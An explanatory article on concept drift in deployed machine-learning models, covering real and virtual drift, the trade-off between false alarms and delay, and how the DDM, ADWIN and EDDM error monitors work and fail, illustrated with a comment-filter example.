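# Concept drift detection in deployed machine learning and its blind spots

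## What concept drift is and what a monitor can see

Concept drift is a change over time in the data that a machine-learning model handles. Engineers fit a model to past cases, each pairing an input with a correct answer, and then use it on new ones. The model works well only while the new cases resemble the old. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) followed a rule for identifying bad borrowers through the records of 92,258 customers who took out personal loans from a major UK bank between 1993 and 1997. The rule's coefficients stayed the same, but its performance got worse because the customers had changed. Hand notes that lenders update such rules every few months for this reason.

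A drift detector is a statistical test that monitors a deployed model's inputs, outputs or mistakes and raises an alarm when they change. Whether it can detect a change depends on which of these it monitors and on what has changed.

### Real drift and virtual drift

A data stream is a series of cases that arrive one after another, each with an input X and, sometimes, a label Y, the answer that goes with that input. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of input and label. It splits into two factors:

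P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X) describes which inputs arrive, and how often. P(Y|X), the probability of Y given X, describes which answer belongs to a given input. Concept drift is any change over time in P(X,Y), the product of the two. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) points out that either factor can change alone, or both can change together.

Real drift is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the same input should now get a different answer. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of someone who reads property news while looking for an apartment. Articles about dwelling houses are relevant to this reader, and those about holiday homes are not. After the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, articles about holiday homes become relevant and those about dwelling houses no longer are. The news portal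 still publishes the same mix of articles in the same style.

Virtual drift is a change in P(X) alone. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, imagine a team that trains a car detector only on pictures from sunny days. When rain and snow come, the pictures look different, but a car is still a car. The detector may well start to miss cars, since it never learned from snowy pictures, so virtual drift can do harm even though no right answer has changed. (Older papers use "virtual drift" in several conflicting senses, which Gama and colleagues list.)

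The distinction matters for monitoring because real drift can occur without any change in the inputs. Someone who studied only the stream of property articles would see no change on the day the reader bought the house. Methods for real drift therefore typically rely on feedback about the model's performance. According to Gama and colleagues, these methods can often handle drift in the inputs too, but methods built for input drift can't be relied on to handle real drift.

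Real drift is defined statistically, whatever its cause. In a medical case that Barboza and colleagues describe, sicker patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the mix of mild and severe cases changes and nobody records severity, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes too. This counts as real drift, even though the treatment works as well as before for a patient of given severity.

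### How a change unfolds

Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. In sudden drift, one concept replaces another between two cases, as when a chemical plant swaps a sensor for one with a different calibration. In incremental drift, the stream passes through many intermediate concepts, as when a sensor slowly wears out. In gradual drift, the old and new concepts both stay fixed, but cases come from the new one more and more often. The property reader would be an example of gradual drift if they kept going back to apartment listings for a while before settling on holiday homes. In recurring drift, an old concept returns, as happens with fashions and seasons. A single outlier doesn't count as drift.

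*Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) describes a debate over whether incremental and gradual drift differ at all, and defines them formally so that they differ but can overlap. Its example of incremental drift is card fraud during the spread of cards with RFID chips. The new kinds of fraud become more common until everybody has a new card, and then the drift stops. This example could also be described as a shifting mixture of two fixed concepts.

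### False alarms, power and delay

Suppose a website receives 10,000 comments a day and runs a filter that flags harassment. Each day reviewers check 100 randomly chosen comments against a written handbook. The filter disagrees with the reviewers on 10% of these comments.

Even if nothing changes, the daily count of disagreements will vary around ten. If each of the 100 reviewed comments has an independent 10% chance of producing a disagreement, the count has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3, so a day with seven or fourteen is not unusual. The count chosen as the alarm threshold affects three quantities. The false alarm rate is how often the detector signals a change when none has happened. Power is the probability that it signals a change that has happened. Detection delay is the time, or the number of cases, between the change and the alarm.

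Take the simplest possible detector, which raises an alarm whenever a single day's count reaches some threshold, and suppose that the true rate of disagreement jumps from 10% to 15%. The binomial distribution gives these figures:

| Alarm threshold (disagreements in a day) | False alarms while the rate is 10% | Power within a week of the jump | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | one in 25 days | 98% | 2.3 days |
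| 20 | one in about 500 days | 55% | 9.4 days |

The stricter threshold nearly eliminates false alarms, but it adds a week of delay and has a good chance of missing the jump in its first week. Any threshold involves a tradeoff between false alarms and delay, because a bad day under the old rate can produce the same count as an ordinary day under the new one. The site could reduce both by checking more comments. If reviewers checked 400 a day, the same jump would be 3.3 standard deviations above the old average instead of 1.7, but the site would have to pay for four times as much reviewing.

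Published comparisons show the same trade-off, but not in every case. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran ADWIN and DDM, two standard detectors that monitor the error rate, on an artificial stream with gradual drift. When a simple naive Bayes model made the predictions, ADWIN took 518 cases on average to detect a change and raised a false alarm every 9,728 cases. DDM took 2,689 cases and raised a false alarm only every 238,456, but it missed 70% of the changes, compared with 40% for ADWIN. When they replaced the model with a decision tree, DDM was slower than ADWIN, missed more changes and raised false alarms more often, once every 1,408 cases. The trade-off therefore holds when one detector's threshold is adjusted, but there may be none between two detectors, and their ranking can depend on the model they monitor. One way to make comparisons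 fairer, used in *What Changed?* (2026), is to tune every detector on streams without drift until it raises no false alarms, and only then test it on streams that do change.

Accepting many false alarms in order to detect drift sooner is risky. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) worries that engineers who live with constant alarms begin to ignore them or switch them off. Singh simulated thirty days of monitoring on data with no drift. The population stability index, a common industry measure that compares histograms of the inputs, raised an alarm on all thirty days when each day's batch held 50 cases, and on 29 days when it held 100. With batches of 200, it raised an alarm on fewer than two days on average.

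All of these figures come from streams in which the experimenter knew whether and when a change happened. Iovine and colleagues can sort alarms into true, repeated and false only because they know the date of each change. The owners of a comment filter have no such record, so they have to work out whether each alarm is false.

### Three things called the target

In machine learning "the target" usually means Y, the variable that the model tries to predict. In ordinary speech it means what people are aiming at. With the comment filter it helps to keep three things apart:

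- The *prediction* is the filter's own verdict on a comment.
- The *recorded label* is the answer that the monitoring system stores as correct, whoever or whatever supplied it. Here it is the reviewer's verdict under the handbook.
- The *intended label* is the answer that the system's designers, on reflection, now want for that comment.

A mildly rude comment might be one of four hundred aimed at the same person in an afternoon. Under the handbook, reviewers judge each comment by its own words, so they label this one "acceptable". The filter lets it through, and the monitoring system counts that as a correct prediction because it matches the label. But after a month of complaints about pile-ons, the designers would now want the comment flagged.

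An error monitor is a detector that tracks the stream of right and wrong predictions, where a prediction counts as right if it matches the recorded label. The designers care about whether predictions match the labels they intend, and the two error rates can differ widely. Suppose the filter disagrees with the reviewers' labels on 10% of comments, and the designers would now overrule the handbook on 8% of comments. If the filter already disagreed with the reviewers on all of that 8%, it departs from the designers' wishes on only 2% of comments. If it agreed with the reviewers on all of that 8%, it departs from the designers' wishes on 18%, but the monitor shows 10% in both cases.

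The literature on drift normally takes the label as given. In the standard procedure that Gama and colleagues describe, the model predicts, and then "after some time we receive the true label". Iovine and colleagues likewise write that "the true label" is observed after each prediction. This is reasonable for many applications. A shop that forecasts food sales learns the next day what it sold, and that figure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The assumption also works for the property reader, whose own clicks supply the labels. When the reader's wishes change, so do the clicks, and the change appears in the stream as real drift.

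With the filter, the wishes belong to the designers, the labels come from the reviewers, and a document stands between them. Call it a *change of target* when the intended label changes for some inputs, whether or not the recorded labels follow. If the designers rewrite the handbook and the reviewers apply the new version, the recorded labels follow and the stream contains real drift, which an error monitor has some chance of catching. If the designers change their minds and the handbook stays as it was, P(X,Y), as the monitoring system records it, need not change at all. (This is also different from what Barboza and colleagues call "target drift", a change in the mechanism that produces Y. In the filter, that mechanism is the reviewers and their handbook.)

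This problem is not limited to comment filters. Hand observed that the classical theory of classification assumes well-defined classes, while in practice people often draw the boundaries and may redraw them. For example, lenders commonly count a customer as defaulting after three months of arrears, but four months might suit them better in a different economy. Hand rightly treats this separately from labelling errors, because reviewers can apply a handbook without mistakes and still record answers that the designers no longer want.

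Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, studies revisions that somebody has written down. When a monitoring rule for transactions drops its threshold from 5,000 to 3,000 units, the correct label changes for every stored transaction between the two figures, though the transactions themselves haven't changed. Lamaakal argues that an organisation has little reason to wait for prediction errors to reveal a revision it made itself, and should use the revision directly to determine which old labels to redo. That seems right, but it requires a written revision, and people's concepts also change without one. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, use the term "concept evolution" for changes in a labeller's own notion of a category, which can make the labels inconsistent.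 Inconsistent labels are evidence in the data that the concept changed, but there is no such evidence when the concept changes in the mind of a designer who labels nothing.

### The monitoring chain

Monitoring the filter has six steps. Comments arrive (input). The filter flags them or lets them through (prediction). Reviewers label a sample according to the handbook (review). Software turns the results into a number, such as the share of disagreements over the past week (statistic). If the number crosses a threshold, the software notifies someone (alarm), and that person investigates, retrains the filter or decides to do nothing (response).

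Each kind of detector uses data from one link. Input monitors need no labels and use either the comments or the filter's outputs. Error monitors use the review link, where each new label shows whether a prediction was right. The link limits what a detector can find, however good its statistics. In the benchmark of *What Changed?*, D3, a detector that uses only inputs, raised no false alarms but missed every concept change.

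Error monitors also have limits. Iovine and colleagues write that detectors "do not observe drift itself"; they use statistics on a model's performance, so they measure drift only through the model. The paper also treats detection as one-sided, with alarms only for rising error, on the grounds that nobody needs to act on an improvement. That choice is questionable for the comment filter, because if tired reviewers began to copy the filter's verdicts, disagreement would fall and a one-sided detector would raise no alarm.

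The usual response to an alarm also depends on the recorded labels. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives a general algorithm for detectors of this type, in which an alarm leads the system to retrain the model on recent data with "ground truth". For the filter, ground truth means the reviewers' verdicts, so retraining would bring the filter closer to the handbook, including any parts the designers no longer believe in. The designers' present wishes enter the chain only if somebody puts them there, and some changes in those wishes provably leave no trace in any of the six links.

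## Detectors that watch the error rate: DDM and ADWIN

An error monitor receives a stream of ones for errors and zeros for correct predictions. It can only compare how common errors are at different times, so error monitors differ mainly in which part of the past they compare with the present. DDM (Drift Detection Method) compares the error rate since monitoring began with the lowest value that rate has reached. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent cases and compares the error rates of its older and newer parts at every possible split. Both date from the 2000s. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler report in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) that researchers spent most of the following decade extending these and similar early methods.

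### How DDM works

Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced DDM in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004). They start from the expectation that a model's error rate falls or levels off as it learns from more cases, provided the data keep coming from the same distribution. A clear rise then suggests that the distribution has changed. After case number i, DDM computes two quantities:

p_i = (number of errors so far) / i

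s_i = √(p_i × (1 − p_i) / i)

The second is the standard deviation of p_i, assuming that errors are independent and equally likely in every case. It shrinks as cases accumulate because an average over more cases varies less.

DDM also stores a pair of values, p_min and s_min. These are the error rate and standard deviation at the moment when their sum was lowest, and DDM overwrites them whenever p_i + s_i falls below the stored sum. After each case it checks two conditions:

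Warning: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min

Alarm: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

When the error rate reaches the warning level, DDM starts saving incoming cases. If the alarm follows, the system trains a new model on the saved cases and discards everything older. If the error rate drops back, DDM treats the warning as false and the system keeps the old model.

Suppose reviewers have checked 10,000 comments and disagreed with the comment filter on 1,000 of them. Then p is 0.100 and s is 0.003. If these are also the stored minimum values, the warning level is 0.106 and the alarm level is 0.109. If the true rate of disagreement then jumps to 20%, and disagreements arrive at exactly that rate, the warning comes after 310 further comments and the alarm after 641. The new model therefore gets about 330 training comments, all from after the change. That may be plenty for a small decision tree, but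 a harassment filter trained on 330 comments would probably be worse than the one it replaced, so automatic retraining isn't useful for that kind of model, although the alarm still is.

Just after the minimum, the error rate has to rise by only about two standard deviations to trigger an alarm, rather than the three that the condition suggests, because s_i is also on the left-hand side and almost equals s_min. Gama and colleagues describe the two levels as 95% and 99% confidence. Those percentages would make sense for a single test, but DDM runs its test after every case, so it has thousands of chances to raise a false alarm on a long stream. They derive no false alarm rate for the whole stream.

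The stored minimum can cause false alarms early on. If the model gets the first case right, p and s are both zero, and no later value can be lower. DDM implementations therefore wait, usually for 30 cases, before storing anything. Even so, a filter with a 10% error rate has a 4% chance of making no mistakes in its first 30 cases. The stored values are then zero, and the next mistake sets off the alarm. For a filter with a 2% error rate the chance is 55%, so these false alarms are most likely with the most accurate models.

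### The original tests

Gama and colleagues tested DDM with three learning algorithms on eight artificial data sets, each with 1,000 examples per concept. In the STAGGER data set, objects are described by size, colour and shape. At first only small red objects are positive, then objects that are green or circular, and finally objects of medium or large size. In SINE1, a curve separates the positive points from the negative ones, and the two sides swap labels each time the concept changes. The table gives the final model's error rate without DDM and then with it, for five of the eight data sets.

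| Data set | Perceptron | Neural network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAGGER | 4.8% → 2.9% | 35.1% → 0.2% | 26.5% → 1.6% |
| SINE1 | 12.6% → 11.5% | 48.9% → 1.9% | 49.0% → 8.1% |
| GAUSS | 38.4% → 38.6% | 39.5% → 15.0% | 38.0% → 14.4% |
| MIXED | 10.0% → 11.1% | 24.0% → 6.5% | 49.1% → 46.5% |
| CIRCLES | 41.0% → 41.3% | 23.3% → 22.5% | 20.5% → 10.9% |

On SINE1, a model that learns from the whole stream gets contradictory labels for the same points and ends up little better than chance. DDM removes the contradiction by discarding the examples from before the change, which explains the large gains.

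The perceptron, a simple model that separates two classes with a straight line, gains little from DDM on any of these five data sets and gets slightly worse on three. On CIRCLES, where the positive points lie inside a circle, no straight line can do well before or after a change, so fresh training data can't help much. On SINE1, the perceptron already does fairly well without DDM, probably because it adjusts to each new example and so forgets the old concept by itself. The paper concludes that DDM works independently of the learning algorithm, and that it helps more when the algorithm can represent more complicated concepts. The table supports the second conclusion better than the first. Even a flexible model doesn't always benefit, since the decision tree still gets nearly half its cases wrong on MIXED.

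The paper also uses real data, 45,312 half-hourly records from the electricity market of New South Wales between 1996 and 1998. The model predicts whether the price is above or below its average over the previous 24 hours. On the last day of the data, a decision tree trained on all earlier records had an error rate of 0.187, one trained on the last year's records 0.125, and one trained on the records that DDM selected 0.104. The best of 134 different starting points for the training data, chosen using the test answers, did no better than DDM. But the last day has only 48 records, so the three error rates correspond to nine, six and five mistakes, and DDM beat training on the last year by just one. The test on the last week, with 336 records, is more informative. There DDM's selection led to about 67 mistakes, compared with 79 for all the data, 83 for the last year and 64 for the best starting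 point.

Nobody knows when the electricity market changed, or whether it did in the relevant sense, so better predictions are the only evidence that DDM's alarms were right. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) call it a fallacy to infer drift from better predictions, since retraining on recent data can improve a model whether or not anything has changed. In their own results on the same records, a naive Bayes model (a simple statistical classifier) was right 76.3% of the time without a detector and 82.4% with DDM, while a rule that just repeated the previous label was right 84.8% of the time. High prices tend to persist from one half-hour to the next, so any method that favours recent cases benefits.

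To check for false alarms, Gama and colleagues ran DDM with a decision tree on census records from a single point in time, and it raised none. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one data set and one learner, and later tests were much less favourable.

### Relatives of DDM

DDM is a type of control chart, a tool factories use to notice when a production process goes wrong. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) traces another control chart, the Page–Hinkley test, to a method Page published in 1954. This test adds up the amounts by which the errors exceed their running average plus a small allowance, and raises an alarm when the sum rises far enough above its lowest point. Small excesses can therefore add up and trigger an alarm.

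An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart gives recent cases more weight. After each case it computes z_t = (1 − λ) × z_(t−1) + λ × x_t, where x_t is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and it raises an alarm when z_t exceeds the usual error rate by a set number of standard deviations. Khan and Sadaoui give 0.2 as a suggested value of λ. At that value, two errors in a row raise z from 0.10 to 0.42, so the chart has a very short memory and its designers have to set the alarm limit carefully. The Hoeffding Drift Detection Method (HDDM) replaces DDM's normal approximation with Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds for averages of any independent quantities with a limited range. Bayram and colleagues describe two versions of HDDM, one for sudden drift and one for gradual.

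### How ADWIN works

All these charts need either a baseline or a rate of forgetting, and somebody has to choose it. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from Time-Changing Data with Adaptive Windowing*, wanted the data to determine how far back the detector should look. Their window W grows by one case at a time. After each addition, ADWIN goes through every way of splitting W into an older part, with n₀ cases, and a newer part, with n₁ cases. If the error rates of the two parts differ by at least a threshold ε_cut for any split, ADWIN drops cases from the old end and tests again. It stops when every remaining split shows a difference smaller than the threshold. (A draft of the paper in circulation prints this stopping condition the wrong way round.)

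While the error rate is stable, the window therefore keeps growing and its average becomes a more precise estimate of that rate. After a change, the window shrinks until it holds mostly new cases. The shrinking serves as the alarm, and the remaining cases can be used to train a new model.

The threshold depends on the sizes of the two parts, on the total n = n₀ + n₁, and on a number δ that the user chooses:

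ε_cut = √( (1 / 2m) × ln(4n / δ) ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

The quantity m works as an effective sample size. It is always smaller than the smaller of the two parts, so a huge old part can't make up for a tiny new one. The logarithm contains n because ADWIN tests nearly n splits at once, and the more splits it tests, the likelier it is that one of them shows a large difference by luck. (Bayram and colleagues print the test with 2 × ε_cut as the threshold, which would double the difference that ADWIN needs. Khan and Sadaoui print it with ε_cut.)

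Bifet and Gavaldà prove two guarantees, both for a single step of the algorithm:

1. If the true error rate has been constant throughout the window, the probability that ADWIN shrinks the window at this step is at most δ.
2. If for some split the true error rates of the two parts differ by more than 2 × ε_cut, then with probability at least 1 − δ ADWIN shrinks the window to the newer part or to something shorter.

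Both follow from Hoeffding's inequality. For a given split, the probability that the observed difference between the two averages is off from the true difference by ε or more is at most 2 × exp(−2mε²). Setting ε = ε_cut makes this bound δ/(2n). If the error rate is constant, the true difference is zero, so the chance of a false cut at any one split is at most δ/(2n). There are fewer than n splits, so the total chance of a false cut is less than δ/2. If the true difference exceeds 2 × ε_cut, the observed difference can fall below ε_cut only if it is off by more than ε_cut, which again has probability at most δ/(2n).

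The first guarantee applies to each step separately, so at δ = 0.002, a common default, it allows an average of up to twenty false cuts in 10,000 cases. In practice ADWIN makes far fewer, because Hoeffding's bound is loose and the tests at successive steps use almost the same data. The proof also assumes that cases are independent. A comment filter's mistakes may well come in clusters, for example when a hundred people repeat the same borderline joke in an hour, and clusters make false cuts more likely. ADWIN tests the absolute difference in error rates, so it responds to falls as well as rises. If the model is still learning, ADWIN can cut the window on stable data because the model has improved. It could also detect the fall in recorded errors if the comment filter's tired reviewers began to copy its verdicts.

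The threshold with the clean proof is too cautious for everyday use. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance, which for a stream of zeros and ones is 0.25, while a stream with 10% errors has a variance of 0.09. In their experiments Bifet and Gavaldà therefore use a threshold based on the variance σ² that the window actually shows:

ε_cut = √( (2/m) × σ² × ln(2/δ′) ) + (2 / 3m) × ln(2/δ′), where δ′ = δ / ln n

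They show that the guarantees carry over to this version up to the error of a normal approximation.

Testing every split would be slow, since a window of a million cases has 999,999 of them. ADWIN therefore compresses the window into buckets and stores only the number of cases and the number of errors in each. A new case starts as a bucket of size 1. When there are too many buckets of one size, say more than five, ADWIN merges the two oldest into one of twice the size. Recent cases are therefore in small buckets and old ones in large buckets, and fewer than a hundred buckets cover a million cases. ADWIN tests only the splits between buckets, so it locates changes less exactly, but a change a few hundred cases ago is still within a few dozen cases of a boundary.

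### Why a long stable period slows DDM

Suppose a model's error rate jumps from 10% to 20% after a stable period. The table gives the number of cases each method needs after the jump if errors arrive exactly at their expected rate. For ADWIN, δ is 0.002 and one split falls exactly at the jump.

| Stable cases before the jump | DDM | ADWIN, threshold used in practice | ADWIN, threshold from Hoeffding's inequality |
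|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 239 | 449 | about 4,200 |
| 10,000 | 641 | 285 | 923 |
| 100,000 | 1,936 | 281 | 966 |

DDM is faster than ADWIN after a short stable period and about seven times slower after a long one, because DDM averages over every case since it started. After 10,000 stable cases, the overall error rate must rise by about 0.006 before DDM detects the change. By then the average covers more than 10,600 cases, so the rise takes 64 extra errors, which accumulate over 641 cases at ten extra errors per hundred. After 100,000 stable cases, a rise of only 0.0019 is enough, but the average covers 102,000 cases, so it takes 194 extra errors. The required rise shrinks with the square root of the number of past cases, while the effect of each new error shrinks with the number itself, so the delay for this jump is roughly six times the square root of the length of the stable period.

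ADWIN compares new cases with old ones instead of mixing them. Once there are many old cases, their error rate is known precisely and adding more doesn't help, so the delay settles at around 280 cases. After only 1,000 stable cases, the old error rate is still uncertain, so ADWIN takes more new cases to detect a change. The Hoeffding threshold makes this effect extreme.

At the comment filter's 100 reviews a day, 1,000 stable cases take ten days. If the change came then, DDM would raise the alarm in two and a half days and ADWIN in four and a half. If it came after 100,000 stable cases, or almost three years, ADWIN would need about three days and DDM nineteen. Real delays would vary around these figures, because errors can come sooner or later by chance and because DDM's error rate may be well above its stored minimum when the change comes. ADWIN software often runs the test only every few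 dozen cases, which adds a short delay.

Other methods avoid DDM's problem by giving less weight to old data or discarding it. An EWMA chart's memory stays the same length however long the stream has run. The Reactive Drift Detection Method (RDDM) keeps DDM's formulas but, as Bayram and colleagues describe, periodically removes old cases when a concept has lasted a long time. Its developers report that it usually detects drift earlier than DDM. Restarting DDM every few weeks could give the owner of a deployed system much of the same benefit, but it would also lead to more of the false alarms that DDM tends to raise soon after it starts.

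### Why published comparisons disagree

ADWIN is the safer choice by reputation, though test results are less clear. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) calls it the "gold standard" among error-based detectors and says it handles both sudden and gradual drift without manual tuning.

*What Changed?* ran several detectors at their default settings on artificial streams of 20,000 cases, with ten random versions of each kind of stream. DDM raised an alarm on 80% of the streams in which nothing changed. ADWIN raised fewer false alarms, but it missed 60% of the changes on SEA, a data set in which the boundary between the classes moves by a moderate amount. Some of ADWIN's misses may be explained by the model used in the test, a logistic classifier that kept learning from each case. A model that adapts to the new concept brings its error rate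 back down before the detector has seen enough errors to raise an alarm. None of the settings tried for DDM eliminated its false alarms, and the Page–Hinkley test avoided false alarms only at a threshold that missed every change on SEA.

Iovine and colleagues found almost the reverse. Across 16 data sets, also at default settings, DDM and Page–Hinkley raised few false alarms but had long delays. ADWIN found the largest share of the changes and was among the fastest, but raised more false alarms. The two studies used different models to produce the errors, which may partly explain the contradiction. Iovine and colleagues used a simple model that predicts the most common label among similar recent cases, and they report that DDM's results varied more than most when they changed this model's settings. The early minimum could also contribute, since it makes DDM's false alarms depend on how accurate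 the model is in its first few dozen cases, but neither study tests this.

Default settings are another source of disagreement. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) shuffled each of seven real data sets to remove any existing drift, then inserted changes at random points. To choose a detector's settings for one data set, they tuned it on the other six. Detectors did significantly better with these settings than with their defaults. The best of the 14 detectors were SEED, a descendant of ADWIN; STEPD, which compares accuracy in a short recent window with accuracy before it; and ABCD, which doesn't use errors at all. Shuffling lets researchers know when the data changed, but it also removes seasonal patterns and clusters of similar cases, which cause many false alarms in real use.

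If the only goal is an accurate model, the choice of detector may matter less than these rankings suggest. Khan and Sadaoui retrained a naive Bayes model on the Australian electricity data whenever a detector raised an alarm. With nine of the eleven single detectors they tested, the model scored 0.75 on a standard measure of how well it separated the two classes. These equal scores don't show that the detectors are equally good at telling whether something has changed, because detectors that raise very different alarms can lead to the same score.

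### What error monitors miss even with perfect labels

So far the difficulty has been one of statistics: too few cases, or too much noise. Suppose now that the stream is long, that every label arrives at once, and that every recorded label is exactly what the designers intend. An error monitor can still miss real drift, because it registers only a net figure. When the right answers change, some predictions that used to be right become wrong, and some that used to be wrong become right. If the model and the mix of inputs stay the same,

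change in error rate = P(right before, wrong now) − P(wrong before, right now)

A monitor that tracks the error rate measures only the difference between the share of predictions that have gone from right to wrong and the share that have gone from wrong to right. If each share is 5%, one prediction in ten has changed, but the error rate is the same.

A change can also be too small to register even when nothing cancels it out. Suppose a new rule affects 1% of comments, perhaps all those about a particular group of people, and the filter gets them all wrong from then on. Its error rate rises from 10% to 11%. After 10,000 stable cases, DDM needs about 28,900 further cases on average to detect the change, which takes more than nine months at 100 reviews a day. The expected difference never reaches ADWIN's threshold, because that would require an m of nearly 20,000 and m can't exceed the 10,000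 cases in the old part.

In *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (2023), Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues study how closely a model's errors reflect real drift. They consider a whole class of models, such as all straight-line classifiers, rather than one fixed model, and ask whether the best model in the class changes. They say a class has "model drift" if using a separate best model for each period gives fewer errors than using the best single model for the whole stream. Detectors that rely on errors treat model drift as a sign of real drift, but Hinder and colleagues show that each can occur without the other.

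Real drift can occur without model drift. Suppose the comment filter removes all emoji before it reads a comment. Reviewers used to flag comments with a snake emoji and let through otherwise identical ones with a clown. Then the handbook changes, and they flag the clown and let through the snake. Each kind makes up 5% of comments. The filter can't tell them apart and lets both through, so 5% of its predictions are wrong both before and after the change. Retraining wouldn't help, since the best filter that ignores emoji is the same as before. The right answer has changed for one comment in ten, but the error rate hasn't changed, so neither DDM nor ADWIN has anything to detect.

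Hinder and colleagues prove that every sufficiently simple class of models has cases where the right answers change but the best model and its error rate do not. They argue by counting. Flagging everything above some cut-off gives only nine distinct rules for eight different inputs in a row. Each rule makes between zero and eight mistakes, so there are at most 9 × 9 = 81 combinations of a best rule and its number of mistakes. But there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label the inputs, so some different labellings must share the same best rule and number of mistakes. If the right answers switch between two such labellings, the best rule and its error rate stay the same. The general theorem covers any class of two-way classifiers with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

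The opposite failure is a rise in errors without real drift. Suppose a power company predicts high or low electricity demand from the temperature, with a rule that can use only one cut-off. In summer, when temperatures run from 15 to 35 degrees, demand is high above 25 because people cool their homes. In winter, when they run from −5 to 15, demand is high below 5 because people heat them. A given temperature has the same right answer all year, so there is only virtual drift. But although one cut-off can fit each season perfectly, no single cut-off fits both, so the summer rule fails in winter and an error monitor raises an alarm.

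Whether that alarm counts as false depends on what its recipient wants. The warning is useful to the company, which needs a different rule for the winter or a better kind of model. The company would be wrong only if it concluded that customers had changed their habits. In other cases, the usual response of retraining the model achieves little. *What Changed?* reports that retraining after real drift raised accuracy from 0.604 to 0.862 on STAGGER. Error monitors also raised alarms on a stream where only the inputs changed, but retraining there used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy only from 0.894 to 0.896.

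A richer class of models reduces both problems. Hinder and colleagues prove that model drift and real drift always occur together if the class can approximate any continuous function and performance is measured by squared error. But this result concerns the best possible models, which no one can find from a limited amount of data. A more flexible class needs more data to get close to them, and data from the new concept are scarce after a change.

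Hinder and colleagues conclude that no universal detector of real drift exists, meaning one that gives correct alarms with high probability for every possible stream, given enough data. This limit applies to all detectors, including those that don't use a model's errors. To establish real drift, a detector has to show that the label depends on time even when the input is the same. Statisticians call this a test of conditional independence, and Hinder and colleagues cite a proof by Shah and Peters (2020) that no such test can work without assumptions about the data. For example, hardly any long comment appears twice, so a detector has to compare the labels of similar comments. If an old comment was acceptable and a similar new one isn't, either the standard has changed or the small difference between the comments matters. To tell which, the detector has to assume something about how quickly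 the right label changes as comments become less similar. Such assumptions are often reasonable, so detection can still work, but a detector that succeeds on one kind of data may fail on another.

The proofs don't show how often the failures occur in practice. To measure this, Hinder and colleagues built streams of six blocks of 250 cases each, with controlled changes. With an ensemble of nearest-neighbour models, each predicting from the most similar past cases, DDM caught the real drift in 96% of runs on electricity data, but it also raised alarms in an average of 5.4 out of seven stretches without any drift. On STAGGER, the same combination caught every real drift and raised alarms in only 0.44 of the seven. ADWIN, with a single model that learned simple rules, caught 32% of the real drifts on the electricity data and raised alarms in one of the seven stretches without drift. Blocks of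 250 cases put ADWIN at a disadvantage, because it needs more cases than that to detect a jump in the error rate from 10% to 20%, and ensembles raise more alarms because they contain several detectors. Even so, results varied widely between data sets. Hinder and colleagues suggest looking first for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, for which universal detectors do exist, and only then testing whether the relation between inputs and labels has changed.

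## Gradual and recurring drift, and the case for regular retraining

An error monitor works best when the current error rate is clearly different from the past rate. If a model gets worse slowly, the baseline already includes part of the change.

In Bifet and Gavaldà's simulations, ADWIN reacted much more slowly to gradual drift than to sudden drift. When the average of a stream fell from 0.8 to 0.4 at once, ADWIN reacted within 10 steps. When the average fell steadily from 0.8 to 0.2 over 1,000 steps, ADWIN took about 200 steps to react, and by then the average had already fallen by 0.12.

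### Slow drift and EDDM

When the error rate rises slowly, the first new cases are hardly worse than the old ones, so including them barely raises DDM's average. They can even lower the stored minimum, and with it the alarm level, because at first s_i shrinks faster than p_i grows. ADWIN has trouble because a stretch of recent cases short enough to have a clearly higher error rate is too short to estimate that rate precisely, while a longer stretch includes cases from when the rise had barely begun.

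EDDM (Early Drift Detection Method), which Baena-García and colleagues published in 2006, is an attempt to do better on slow drift. According to scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.EDDM*, the documentation of one software version, it measures how many cases pass between one error and the next. After each error it updates the average distance p′ and the standard deviation s′ of the distances, and it stores the values at which p′ + 2s′ was highest. It then computes a ratio:

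r = (p′ + 2s′) / (p′_max + 2s′_max)

EDDM issues a warning when r falls below 0.95 and an alarm when r falls below 0.90. If the comment filter has a 10% error rate, the distances between its errors average 10 cases with a standard deviation of about 9.5, so p′ + 2s′ is 29. EDDM raises the alarm when this sum drops below 26.1, which corresponds to an overall error rate of about 11.1%.

The average distance between errors is the inverse of the error rate, so EDDM uses little information that DDM doesn't. The main difference is that DDM's margin shrinks as cases accumulate, while EDDM always requires a fall of one tenth. The table compares the two with ADWIN when the filter's error rate rises from 10% to 20%, either at once or linearly over 10,000 cases. It gives the number of cases from the start of the rise to the alarm, assuming errors arrive exactly at their expected rate and ADWIN uses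 its practical threshold with δ = 0.002.

| Stable cases before the rise | Type of rise | DDM | EDDM | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | sudden | 239 | 186 | 449 |
| 1,000 | slow | about 4,900 | about 3,000 | about 6,500 |
| 10,000 | sudden | 641 | about 1,860 | 285 |
| 10,000 | slow | about 4,300 | about 6,500 | about 4,600 |

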